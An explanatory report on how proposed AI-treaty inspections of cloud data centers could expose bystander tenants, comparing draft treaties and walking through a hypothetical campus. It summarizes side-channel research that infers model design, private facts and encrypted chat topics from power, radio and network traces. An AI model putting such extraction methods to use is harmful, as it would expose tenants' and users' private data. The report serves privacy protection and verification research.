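# Protecting cloud customers when treaty inspectors audit AI data centers

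## Cloud tenants and proposed AI treaty inspections

An AI treaty inspection would bring foreign or international officials into a data center to check that nobody is using its machines to break limits that states have agreed on, such as a cap on the size of AI training jobs. Several research groups have drafted terms for these inspections. A practical difficulty for their drafts is that cloud companies rent out a lot of AI hardware, and a single site may serve thousands of customers at once, most of whom have no connection with what the inspectors came to check. A careless inspection could still show a rival government who those customers are and what they run.

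A tenant is any customer that rents computing from a cloud provider, whether a student with one chip or an AI company with fifty thousand. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, are cloud providers with very large data centers. The inspectorate is the body that sends the inspectors, which may be an international organization or an agency of another state.

### How tenants share the machines

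AI work runs on specialized chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, whose H100 chip is the common unit of comparison. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one job. In the simplest rental arrangement, an AI developer leases an entire cluster for months or years, and the provider can identify the racks assigned to that tenant.

Providers also rent out chips in small lots, such as one chip or a server with eight, and scheduling software assigns whichever are free. As a result, two competitors may have jobs in neighboring racks, and the same machine may hold a drug company's data in the morning and a game studio's in the afternoon.

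In a model service, the provider runs an AI model, and tenants send it requests over the network and pay by use instead of renting particular chips. Because chips work most efficiently on many requests at once, the serving software usually processes requests from different tenants together. An inspector who examined one chip's memory at a given moment might find text from dozens of companies.

The limits in draft treaties depend on what the chips are doing. Training is the process that creates or changes a model: software runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. The size of either job is a count of floating-point operations, or FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A rough estimate needs only four numbers:

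total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at its peak. Sixteen H100s running at half that rate for a little over a week perform about 10²² FLOP.

### What inspectors would want to know

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors need to establish both that the large AI jobs a state declared ran as described and followed the rules, and that no other large jobs ran in either hidden or known data centers. They point out that much of the work under any rule is identifying which models, data and code someone used, so that tests can follow.

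Tenants most want to keep their content private, meaning their code, data, prompts, outputs and model weights. For an AI developer, the weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. The search for undeclared jobs also affects tenants with nothing to declare, because the operator of a known data center has to account for all its chips to show that no forbidden training is hidden there.

### Where diplomacy stands

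As of late November 2026, no known agreement, in force or under negotiation, lets inspectors into AI data centers. The United States and China do have a dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces it to the May 2026 summit in Beijing, after which China announced the talks as a formal outcome but the United States at first issued no matching statement. By September both governments had confirmed the dialogue and added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mention exchanging views on "risks and benefits" but not inspections. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

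On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, after returning from a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Neither a hotline nor an exchange of testing methods requires foreign officials to enter a data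 center.

Interest in stronger checks comes mostly from outside government. On July 28, 2026, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation, but could after five years of serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 24, 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, still describe some methods as more mature than others and call for more research into arrangements the US and China could both accept. Any account of what inspectors would see therefore rests on researchers' proposals rather than treaty practice.

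### Three proposals compared

The most detailed proposal is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing and that verification could leak sensitive information.

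The draft treaty covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count toward a cluster's total if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work together on a job. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building are enough to be covered. The draft therefore covers practically every AI chip in a cloud data center, no matter how few chips each customer rents.

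Baker and colleagues set the threshold far higher, at thousands of chips used for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone. By the formula above, 2,000 H100s running for three months perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 1,500 times the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. But a higher threshold would miss more of the medium-sized training that a strict treaty would be meant to catch. Scher and colleagues chose a low one because they expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs.

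The third proposal, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, does not specify a number of chips. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties and concluded that an AI treaty should rely first on remote monitoring. Inspectors would visit a facility when monitoring found an anomaly or a member state asked for a visit, and they would also visit the largest facilities routinely. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to call for formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron.

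The three differ most in how much access they give inspectors to tenants' content. Under the MIRI draft, a state must report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts and include all the training code and data. Staff of the treaty's technical body may examine the data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what and safeguards against copying. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve the run in writing. They may not carry storage devices or data out of the building. But the technical body may demand copies of the model, during training and at the end, and may test models at its own facilities, so the weights could still leave the building despite the ban on removing data.

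Smaller jobs and inference are exempt from the code-and-data review, but the cluster they run on is monitored continuously. Scher and colleagues list cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to confirm that they were what the operator claimed. A rerun requires the original code and inputs, so if the job belongs to a tenant, somebody has to give that tenant's content to whoever reruns it.

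Baker and colleagues propose that machines, rather than inspectors, examine the data. In one of their designs, devices that both sides have vetted tap the traffic between chips and check it against what the operator declared. In another, sensors record power use, and separate trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work. Ideally, the inspectors would learn little beyond whether the declarations are accurate. Of the three designs, this automated approach protects tenants the most, but it is also the least ready, because many of the devices do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. A network tap also carries raw content through a device that a foreign government helped to approve, so the tenant's secrecy depends on that device being secure. Baker and colleagues also propose staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. These need little new technology,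 but they could expose tenant information unrelated to the treaty, because a data center engineer may know a good deal of it.

The Uppsala plan starts with more remote monitoring, using power-grid data, chip export records, "cloud API patterns" and voluntary telemetry. An API is the interface through which a customer's software calls a cloud service. Telemetry means measurements of how machines run, such as power draw or network volume, taken without reading content. Workload classification uses telemetry to try to infer whether a job is training or inference. Such a system might spare tenants many visits, but it would observe them constantly, and patterns of API calls can be revealing in themselves if they identify the caller. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not specify what inspectors could look at once inside. Older treaties address this through managed access, rules that let a site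 hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question.

A tenant's protection also depends on who receives the findings. Among the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, 95% of the bilateral ones had the parties inspect each other, while 47.4% of the multilateral ones used an institution's staff. A US-China agreement that followed the bilateral pattern would have each country's officials inspect the other's data centers. The MIRI draft has an international technical body and requires inspectors on a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, to pass on only what is pertinent to the treaty. But the same article requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, which removes much of that protection for a tenant who fears either government.

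One provision of the draft, intended to make verification easier, could also protect tenants: states should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated ordinary computers. A hospital whose records were stored in a separate building would face much less risk from an inspection. Scher and colleagues do not insist on this separation, since mixed sites are common today and moving equipment is inconvenient. Other provisions could expose more tenants to inspections, because owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger monitored data centers and use them remotely.

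### An invented campus and the people at risk

The campus described below is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A hyperscaler runs it in a country that has joined an inspection agreement. The campus has three clusters with a total of 100,000 AI chips, each as fast as an H100, and ordinary servers nearby.

| Part of the campus | AI chips | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 50,000 | One AI developer, which leases the whole cluster |
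| Cluster B | 30,000 | 200,000 business accounts, which send requests to a model that the provider runs |
| Cluster C | 20,000 | 1,500 tenants, which rent chips in lots |
| Ordinary servers | None | A hospital group, a bank and a foreign ministry |

Running at half its peak speed, Cluster A would pass 10²² FLOP in under four minutes and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for an outright ban, in less than six hours. Inspectors would clearly want to examine it under any of the three proposals. Cluster C is a harder case. Its tenants rent an average of 13 chips each, below the draft's threshold of 16, but the draft still covers them because the chips are housed together. A tenant adapting an existing model on 13 chips around the clock would reach 10²² FLOP in nine days and would have to submit its code and data to the technical body before starting. Baker and colleagues would leave that tenant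 alone, though inspectors might still want proof that the 1,500 small rentals were not parts of one large job.

Suppose the inspectorate flags Cluster A because of its size, its measurements or an accusation. The developer that leases the flagged cluster has the most content at stake. It may be innocent, and even if it is not, the inspectors need to know whether it broke a limit, which is a much narrower question than how its model works.

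Every other tenant on the campus is a bystander tenant, one whose workload is not the reason for the inspection. That includes the tenants of Clusters B and C, the hospital group, the bank and the ministry. If the inspectors flagged Cluster B instead, nearly all the bystanders' requests would pass through the chips under suspicion, and no wall or locked rack would separate them from the target.

The tenants have their own customers, such as the hospital's patients, the bank's depositors, and shoppers who type complaints into a retailer's chatbot that runs on Cluster B. These people have no contract with the cloud provider and probably do not know which provider holds their data.

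Tenants from states outside the agreement are exposed in a different way, because their governments had no part in writing the inspection rules and gain no right to inspect anyone in return. This would apply to the foreign ministry on the campus if its state had not joined. The MIRI draft would let such tenants keep renting chips in member states, under the same monitoring as everyone else, although Scher and colleagues mention barring them altogether as a possible further step.

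## What an inspection could reveal about tenants

Cloud providers already keep many of the records an inspectorate would ask for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on privacy policies and interviews to sort what providers might know into five categories. Customer information covers names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and times of access. Billing-related technical information covers the hardware a tenant ordered and the hours it used. Cluster-level information includes power use and the volume of traffic between machines. A node is a single computer that may hold several AI chips, and node-level information includes how busy each chip and its memory are. Workload-level information is the tenant's code, data and training settings.

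In 2024, cloud providers routinely collected customer, billing and cluster records, and some also collected node-level records. By design, providers typically could not keep or inspect customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues argued that records without this content would probably show whether a large job was training or inference and how much computation it used. They warned in a footnote that some node-level metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

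Later research supports the footnote. Researchers have worked out a model's design, the topic of a conversation and, in one laboratory setting, most of the words from measurements that contain no text or weights. The five categories also leave out what foreign officials could see inside the building or measure with their own instruments.

### On a walk through the halls

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does not let customers tour its data centers, because each building hosts many customers and a tour would expose all of them to physical access by an outsider. Instead, an independent auditor checks the security controls, and customers can read the reports. A treaty inspector is also an outsider, and may work for a government whose companies compete with the tenants.

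No AI inspection is on record, so what inspectors could learn about tenants has to be inferred from how data centers work. Where one customer leases a whole cluster or keeps equipment in a locked cage, a label on the door or a shipping sticker may show the customer's name. Chips rented in small lots carry no tenant's name, since the next job on them may be someone else's, but a console in the operations room may list accounts, alerts and job names. A job name like "fraud-model-retrain" reveals a lot about what the tenant is doing.

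An inspector can also work out an upper limit on a cluster's computing power by counting racks, noting the chip model and looking at the cabling. This matters most to the AI developer in Cluster A. Walking the aisles does not reveal the small tenants of Cluster C, and the main danger for them is that an inspector sees their information on an unattended monitor.

### Names, chip counts and schedules

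Heim and colleagues found that providers already share some customer records with other companies, for purposes such as fraud prevention and marketing, and with authorities when the law requires it. Giving an inspectorate the full customer list would go further, because it would show another state all of the provider's customers at once. A foreign ministry's entry alone could help an intelligence service decide which provider to attack. The list could also contradict a company's public claims, for instance if the company advertises its own AI model while buying answers from the provider's. Internet addresses and access times can be traced to individual employees.

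Chip counts are also sensitive because they can help a competitor work out how much computation a training run uses. In *LLMPrism*, a study of a training platform, researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong write that tenants conceal how many machines their jobs use and how they divide the work (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025). If the developer in Cluster A runs its 50,000 chips for 60 days at half their peak speed, anyone who knows those figures can use the formula for total FLOP to calculate about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A competitor could then make a fair guess at the scale of the next model, and the end of the run would suggest when it might appear.

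Smaller tenants also have schedules to protect. Suppose a trading firm rents 200 chips for two hours every night after the market closes, then suddenly needs them all day. A rival would learn from the schedule alone that something had changed. Replacing the firm's name with an account number may not hide its identity, because the rival knows when the market closes and can look for an account with matching hours.

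Heim and colleagues suggest aggregated and anonymized usage statistics as one way to inform a government without exposing individual companies. Totals would protect tenants reasonably well in Cluster C, which has 1,500 of them, but not in Cluster A, where the total is a single company's usage.

### Cluster measurements

Data center staff watch power and network traffic to keep the machines running. A typical network record lists a transfer's start time, source, destination, size, duration and the switches it crossed, but not the data it carried. Jiang and colleagues studied whether such records could help a provider diagnose slow training jobs that it was not allowed to look inside.

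Their software needed only one minute of records to identify every training job in the evaluation and how each job divided its work among chips. It also reconstructed the timing of the training steps with an error below 0.3%. It works because chips exchange data only with others in the same job, and at regular intervals. The platform, which serves hundreds of internal users and partner organizations, has run the software since October 2024.

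Before that, the provider knew which machines each tenant rented but not how many jobs were running on them. It used records it already had to learn what its tenants had been concealing, and Heim and colleagues listed records of this kind as widely collected. An inspectorate with a copy of the records could do the same. The developer in Cluster A would probably lose the most, because competitors would like to study how it splits one model efficiently across tens of thousands of chips, which is difficult engineering. For tenants in Cluster C, the records would show the number and size of any jobs that span several machines. They would largely miss jobs that fit inside one server, which send little or nothing through the switches. Power readings for the whole of Cluster C would combine 1,500 tenants' usage and show little about any one of them.

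### Chip counters

Individual chips provide a closer view. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters built into Nvidia chips once a second. The counters cover processor and memory activity, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing into and out of the chip. Rahman and Tajdari call these signals "privacy-preserving" and "content-agnostic", which is right in the narrow sense that no counter contains any prompt text or model weights. But tenants also have to worry about what someone could infer from the readings.

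The experiments in *Energon* (2025) used only power and temperature readings, taken seven times a second for two minutes while a chip ran language models. A classifier identified the correct model family 89% of the time on average and 95% at best. In a separate test, it always identified the correct number of attention heads, a basic dimension of modern language models. Such a classifier can choose only among designs in its training data, so a tenant with an unusual model would be safer than one with a popular model.

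Slower readings reveal less. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes a standard Nvidia power reading that averages power over one second, which is too coarse to pick out short bursts of text generation or small batches of requests. Polling it 20 times a second still produces only a smoothed curve. One such reading a second would blend the requests on a Cluster B chip and show very little about any single account. A tenant with a chip to itself is more exposed, because months of readings would still show when it works, how long its jobs last and when it changes its methods.

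How a model is built partly determines whether chip measurements can reveal text. Many large language models are mixtures of experts. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token (a word or a piece of one) through only a few of them. The text influences which experts the model selects. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tested whether someone could reconstruct the text from only a record of these selections.

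Researchers trained a decoder to recover text from the expert selections of gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers that selects four of 32 experts per layer for each token. They trained it on 100 million tokens of web text with the matching selections. On 10 million new tokens, split into passages of 32, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that processed each token's selections separately recovered 63.1%.

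A little arithmetic makes the result less surprising. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so the maximum information in the record for one token is

24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits

Nuriyev and Kulp estimated a tighter upper limit of 206 bits from the selections they observed. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes about 17.6 bits. Much of the record repeats from layer to layer or reflects the surrounding words, but the limit is more than ten times what identifying a token requires.

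The experiment used complete, accurate records from every layer and a decoder trained on the same model. Someone spying on a chip would first have to obtain those records. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *MoEcho* that this is at least partly possible. On their own laboratory servers, they tracked expert activity through four side channels (physical or timing traces that can reveal hidden information) and recovered users' inputs and the models' responses. Neither team tested its method on a busy commercial cluster. The more immediate risk in an inspection may be that an operator mistakes expert-selection logs for performance data and hands them over as telemetry. Nuriyev and Kulp advise companies to protect these logs as carefully as the text itself.

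Ordinary power readings can also reveal private information. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on its own partition of an Nvidia A100 chip and let an account with no special privileges read the whole chip's power 50 times a second. The model kept a compressed memory of earlier conversations, which affected which of its expert subnetworks it used and therefore how long it took to process later requests. Fu and colleagues used the timing of changes in power to infer the ages of synthetic people whose writing the model had processed earlier.

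It helped them a great deal that they knew the model, could send it the same harmless requests repeatedly, and had reference conversations for calibration. An inspector who only reads a log would lack most of these advantages, while one who can send test requests to a running model would have some of them. Fu and colleagues also report that Nvidia responded to the *Energon* findings by recommending that operators turn telemetry off on partitioned chips and in confidential computing, where hardware keeps data encrypted during processing. Following that advice could deprive inspectors of readings from the setups that best separate and protect tenants.

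Putting the inspectors' software on a spare chip would not fully isolate it from tenants either. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a program on one chip estimated the length of a language model's answers on another chip in the same machine by measuring delays in the memory both chips shared. It could also infer that the model had refused a request, if refusals were short. The method works only on models that keep part of their data in the host computer's memory, which limits the number of tenants at risk.

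### Probes and antennas

An operator under suspicion could falsify the readings from its chips' counters, so inspectors may prefer their own instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second, while the chip's own counters update tens of times a second. Heim and colleagues' categories do not include such recordings, because providers do not normally make them.

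Fast measurements of a chip's radio emissions can expose much of a neural network's architecture, which is the arrangement and dimensions of its layers. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an antenna to record emissions from five models of consumer graphics chip at 8 million samples a second. They tried to reconstruct a network's architecture without knowing anything about it beforehand. On 260 networks that their system had not seen before, it identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' dimensions and other settings with 94.0% accuracy.

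The antenna fitted in a backpack and worked through a concrete wall. In tests on one of the chips, accuracy at identifying layers was about 87% at five meters and 42% at seven. A busy Wi-Fi router one meter from the computer lowered accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. A data center hall holds thousands of similar chips emitting at once, and Xiao and colleagues leave even the case of one model running across several chips to future work. Their results are a good reason to stop inspectors from bringing in receivers, but they do not show that someone could copy a large model's architecture from the corridor.

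Weights are harder to steal this way. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer network on a small Nvidia chip, using a probe almost touching the silicon and 20 billion samples a second. They then tried an antenna on a consumer graphics card running a language model with about a billion weights. The emissions clearly showed the number of tokens it generated. From one meter away, through glass, they could also narrow down the value of a single weight, but only with two million recordings and the assumption that they knew its seven neighbors. Horvath and colleagues say that the long-distance attack is not yet practical and that extracting a full model remains difficult. They also note that some companies adapt a public model by adding a small set of new weights, and that a thief would need only those. Many tenants of Cluster C could be using models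 adapted like this.

An inspectorate can avoid collecting much of this detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the useful signal from AI jobs lies mostly below 20,000 cycles a second. Cutting their sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 readings a second, barely affected how well they could tell types of job apart. A probe that filtered out signals above 20,000 cycles a second before storing its readings would lose the fine structure that Xiao and Horvath's teams exploited. It would still collect thousands of times more readings than the *Energon* experiments needed to recognize a model family, so a tenant should assume that inspectors could learn the general design of its model.

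Sampling rate is also only one of several factors in how much readings reveal. Fu and colleagues learned a private fact from 50 readings a second because they could repeat their requests, whereas Horvath and colleagues took millions of samples a second from a meter away and could barely determine one weight. None of these experiments recovered text from readings taken once a second. Slow counters therefore seem much safer for tenants than fast probes, but they can't be called harmless, especially if someone links the readings to a tenant's name and keeps them for months.

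### Captured network traffic

The provider carries its tenants' traffic but has little reason to record its contents. AWS lists network tapping among the attacks its data center security is meant to guard against. Baker and colleagues propose taps between chips, which could pick up raw training data or pieces of a model.

A tap on network traffic at the edge of the campus could give inspectors clues about what customers discuss with a model, even though that traffic is normally encrypted. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each message. Chat services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the sizes and timings form a pattern that varies with the subject.

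In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested at Microsoft whether an eavesdropper could identify the topic of encrypted conversations with 28 commercial language models. They sent each model 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, many times over, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering.

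Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models leaked less, possibly because they send text in larger chunks. Several providers added defenses after McDonald and Bar Or alerted them, but none of the three defenses in the study stopped the leak completely. *NetEcho* (2025) goes beyond identifying topics and reconstructs whole conversations, both prompts and responses, from encrypted traffic. It reports an average success rate of 95% against services that already had defenses.

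A tap at the edge of the campus would capture the encrypted answers going to all 200,000 accounts in Cluster B and the internet addresses they were sent to. An eavesdropper on a café's Wi-Fi faces the same encryption but sees the traffic of only a handful of people. Some of the addresses may lead to individual users, such as a lawyer at a small firm who uses the service directly. If a shopper's chatbot session passes through a retailer's own servers, the address is the retailer's.

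### Content

Tenants control their own code, data and weights, even when all of it sits on the provider's disks. AWS states that its support staff do not have access to customers' data. In a model service, however, the provider's own software has to process each customer's prompt to answer it, so the text exists in readable form somewhere in Cluster B, if only briefly.

Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not check which data a tenant had used in training, or which model it was running, without looking at the code and data directly. They expected confidential computing to change this eventually. Until it does, a rule about training data gives inspectors a reason to examine tenants' code and data, the most sensitive layer. The MIRI draft includes such a review before large training runs.

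Someone who copies an AI developer's weights has the finished product, and the developer can't undo that. Exposing the hospital's records would harm patients for longer, because a medical history, unlike a card number, can't be changed. An inspection might also expose Cluster C tenants' customer databases or unreleased software, which have nothing to do with the treaty.

Even a small sample of a chip's memory can reveal private information. In another part of their study, Fu and colleagues took 8,192 numbers, about 0.15% of what one model had stored about its conversations. From these they identified which of four private facts a synthetic user had mentioned, with 69% accuracy in one run and 83% in another, against 25% for guessing. An inspector who copied a fragment of memory to confirm that a chip was running inference could also copy a customer's private information.

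The table applies all six layers to the invented campus. It assumes that inspectors have full access to each layer and that nobody has removed names or limited the measurements.

| Layer | Cluster A: one AI developer | Cluster B: 200,000 accounts | Cluster C: 1,500 tenants | Ordinary servers: hospital group, bank, ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the halls | The developer's name, and the number and type of its chips | Almost nothing, unless a screen lists accounts | Names and job titles on screens | Names on cages or racks |
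| Customer and billing records | Size and dates of the lease, and so the likely scale of the next model | Who buys AI services, how much and when | Names, chip counts and working hours | The fact that each is a customer, and what it rents |
| Cluster measurements | How the developer divides its training job, and how fast the job runs | Total demand for the service | Number and size of jobs that span several machines | Overall activity |
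| Chip counters and probes | Probable model family; possibly more of the design with fast probes | Design of the provider's model; private details of users under laboratory conditions | Type and hours of each job, and probable model family | Nothing, if inspectors measure only AI chips |
| Captured network traffic | Training data and pieces of the model, if the tap is between chips | Callers' addresses and the topics of some conversations | Raw data from jobs that span several machines | Who connects, and when |
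| Content | Weights, code and training data | Prompts and answers, including those of the accounts' own customers | Code, data and adapted models | Patient files, account balances and diplomatic papers |

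## Flagging clusters without reading tenants' data

An inspectorate could spare most tenants closer scrutiny by starting with the records that reveal the least. The first step, compute accounting, would use the provider's bills, which show how many chips each tenant rented and for how long. That is enough to determine whether a tenant could have run a job near a treaty limit. The inspectorate would rule out tenants well below the limit and apply the second step, workload classification from telemetry, only to the few that remained.

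As Heim and colleagues argued, providers' existing records would probably be enough for both compute accounting and workload classification. The case for compute accounting rests largely on arithmetic. The evidence for workload classification comes mainly from two experiments published in 2026, both run on single machines rather than whole data centers.

### Counting operations

The total for one tenant is again chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization, the share of peak speed that the job achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, so a job that achieves 40% of that gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip. At that rate, performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, and performing 10²⁴ takes about 320. Sixteen chips reach 10²² operations, the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, in 18 days.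 A student with one chip could reach it in 289 days.

Bills show the chip count and the hours, and the manufacturer's data sheet lists the peak speed. Utilization is harder to measure. Nvidia's standard utilization counter records how much of the time a chip was busy, but a busy chip may be doing a lot of arithmetic or very little. The number format matters too, because an H100's peak doubles in 8-bit arithmetic. An inspectorate that trusted nobody's estimate would have to assume that every rented chip ran at its 8-bit peak, which is five times the rate above. Under that assumption, a tenant could be suspected of running a 10²⁴ job after renting 64 chips for 90 days, rather than 320 chips for the same period. Better measurements would spare some tenants further scrutiny, but the provider would have to collect more telemetry from them.

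Bills also include hours when a chip did nothing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power at regular intervals, for example every two weeks. It converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and gives idle capacity its own category, which covers spare machines, downtime and racks not yet in service. A cloud provider would need similar conventions. Otherwise, a Cluster C tenant that reserved 400 chips and used 100 would appear to have used four times as much computing power as it did.

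The provider also has to count by customer rather than by account, since one company may hold several accounts. The network records that show which machines are working on the same job could help confirm that rentals under different names are separate. The count should also include the provider's own work, which matters for Cluster B, where the provider runs its own model. Heim and colleagues warned that an AI company should not be able to escape oversight by classing its usage as internal.

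### Lower thresholds bring in more tenants

Rahman and Tajdari recount that a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations from October 2023 until January 2025. That threshold would now miss many training runs. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to better algorithms and thinks training compute is not enough to judge what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

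Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold on its own could miss some capable models. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for regulating large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That recommendation concerns ordinary regulation, but a treaty that relied only on a 10²⁶ threshold could miss the same models.

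The disclosure immediately raised doubts about treaties that depend on counting operations. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for most such proposals, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more, and that what matters is how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require. Nesov roughly estimated that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations. Neither had training figures for individual models, which Anthropic has not published.

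The table shows what four possible thresholds would mean for the 1,500 tenants who share Cluster C's 20,000 chips. It assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 90 days of continuous use, and at least one chip for every tenant.

| Threshold (operations) | Where the number comes from | Chips needed for 90 days | Most Cluster C tenants that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | The former US reporting rule | About 32,000 | None |
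| 10²⁵ | Anthropic's recommendation for regulators | About 3,200 | 5 |
| 10²⁴ | The MIRI draft's ban | About 320 | 57 |
| 10²² | The MIRI draft's monitoring threshold | About 3 or 4 | All 1,500 |

No tenant in Cluster C could exceed the top threshold, even by renting the entire cluster for 90 days. At the 10²⁴ threshold, the size check would clear at least 96% of the tenants. At 10²² it might clear none, and the inspectorate would have to rely on telemetry from all of them. The developer in Cluster A could exceed all four thresholds within the 90 days. Cluster B could exceed all but the highest, even though it trains nothing, because a size check cannot distinguish a busy chat service from a training run.

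The pressure to lower thresholds is likely to continue. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, so the clusters an inspectorate must monitor shrink at the same rate. At that pace, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to 10²⁴ in a little over four years to keep catching equally capable models. Progress can also come in jumps. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the required computation by a factor of about seven. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms to slow this trend.

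Negotiators could instead stop relying on a computational limit alone. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors, and giving independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes. This would spare the small tenants of Cluster C, but the developer in Cluster A would have to let outsiders test its model and examine its internal processes. Testing models burdens a few developers instead of the many bystander tenants affected by a lower threshold, but it gives outsiders access to much more sensitive information.

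### Telling training from other work

Inference needs only a forward pass, which runs data through the model. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and a step that updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much as processing it once.

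A simple cutoff does not separate training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training workloads on an H100, most of them ordinary inference. They measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory, a standard measure of a workload. About 35% of the configurations fell within the range for training. Their classifier therefore relies mainly on how readings change over time, including whether power rises and falls in a regular cycle.

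To build it, they ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data center chip newer than the H100. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They read nine counters on each chip once a second, collecting about 445,000 sets of readings over 117 chip-hours.

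The classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. It first separates AI work from everything else, then separates training from inference. For the second step, Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power and memory use so that the classifier could not memorize how much power a particular chip draws. They divided the runs into five groups and tested each group with a classifier trained on the other four. They kept all readings from a run in the same group, so no classifier was tested on a run it had been trained on.

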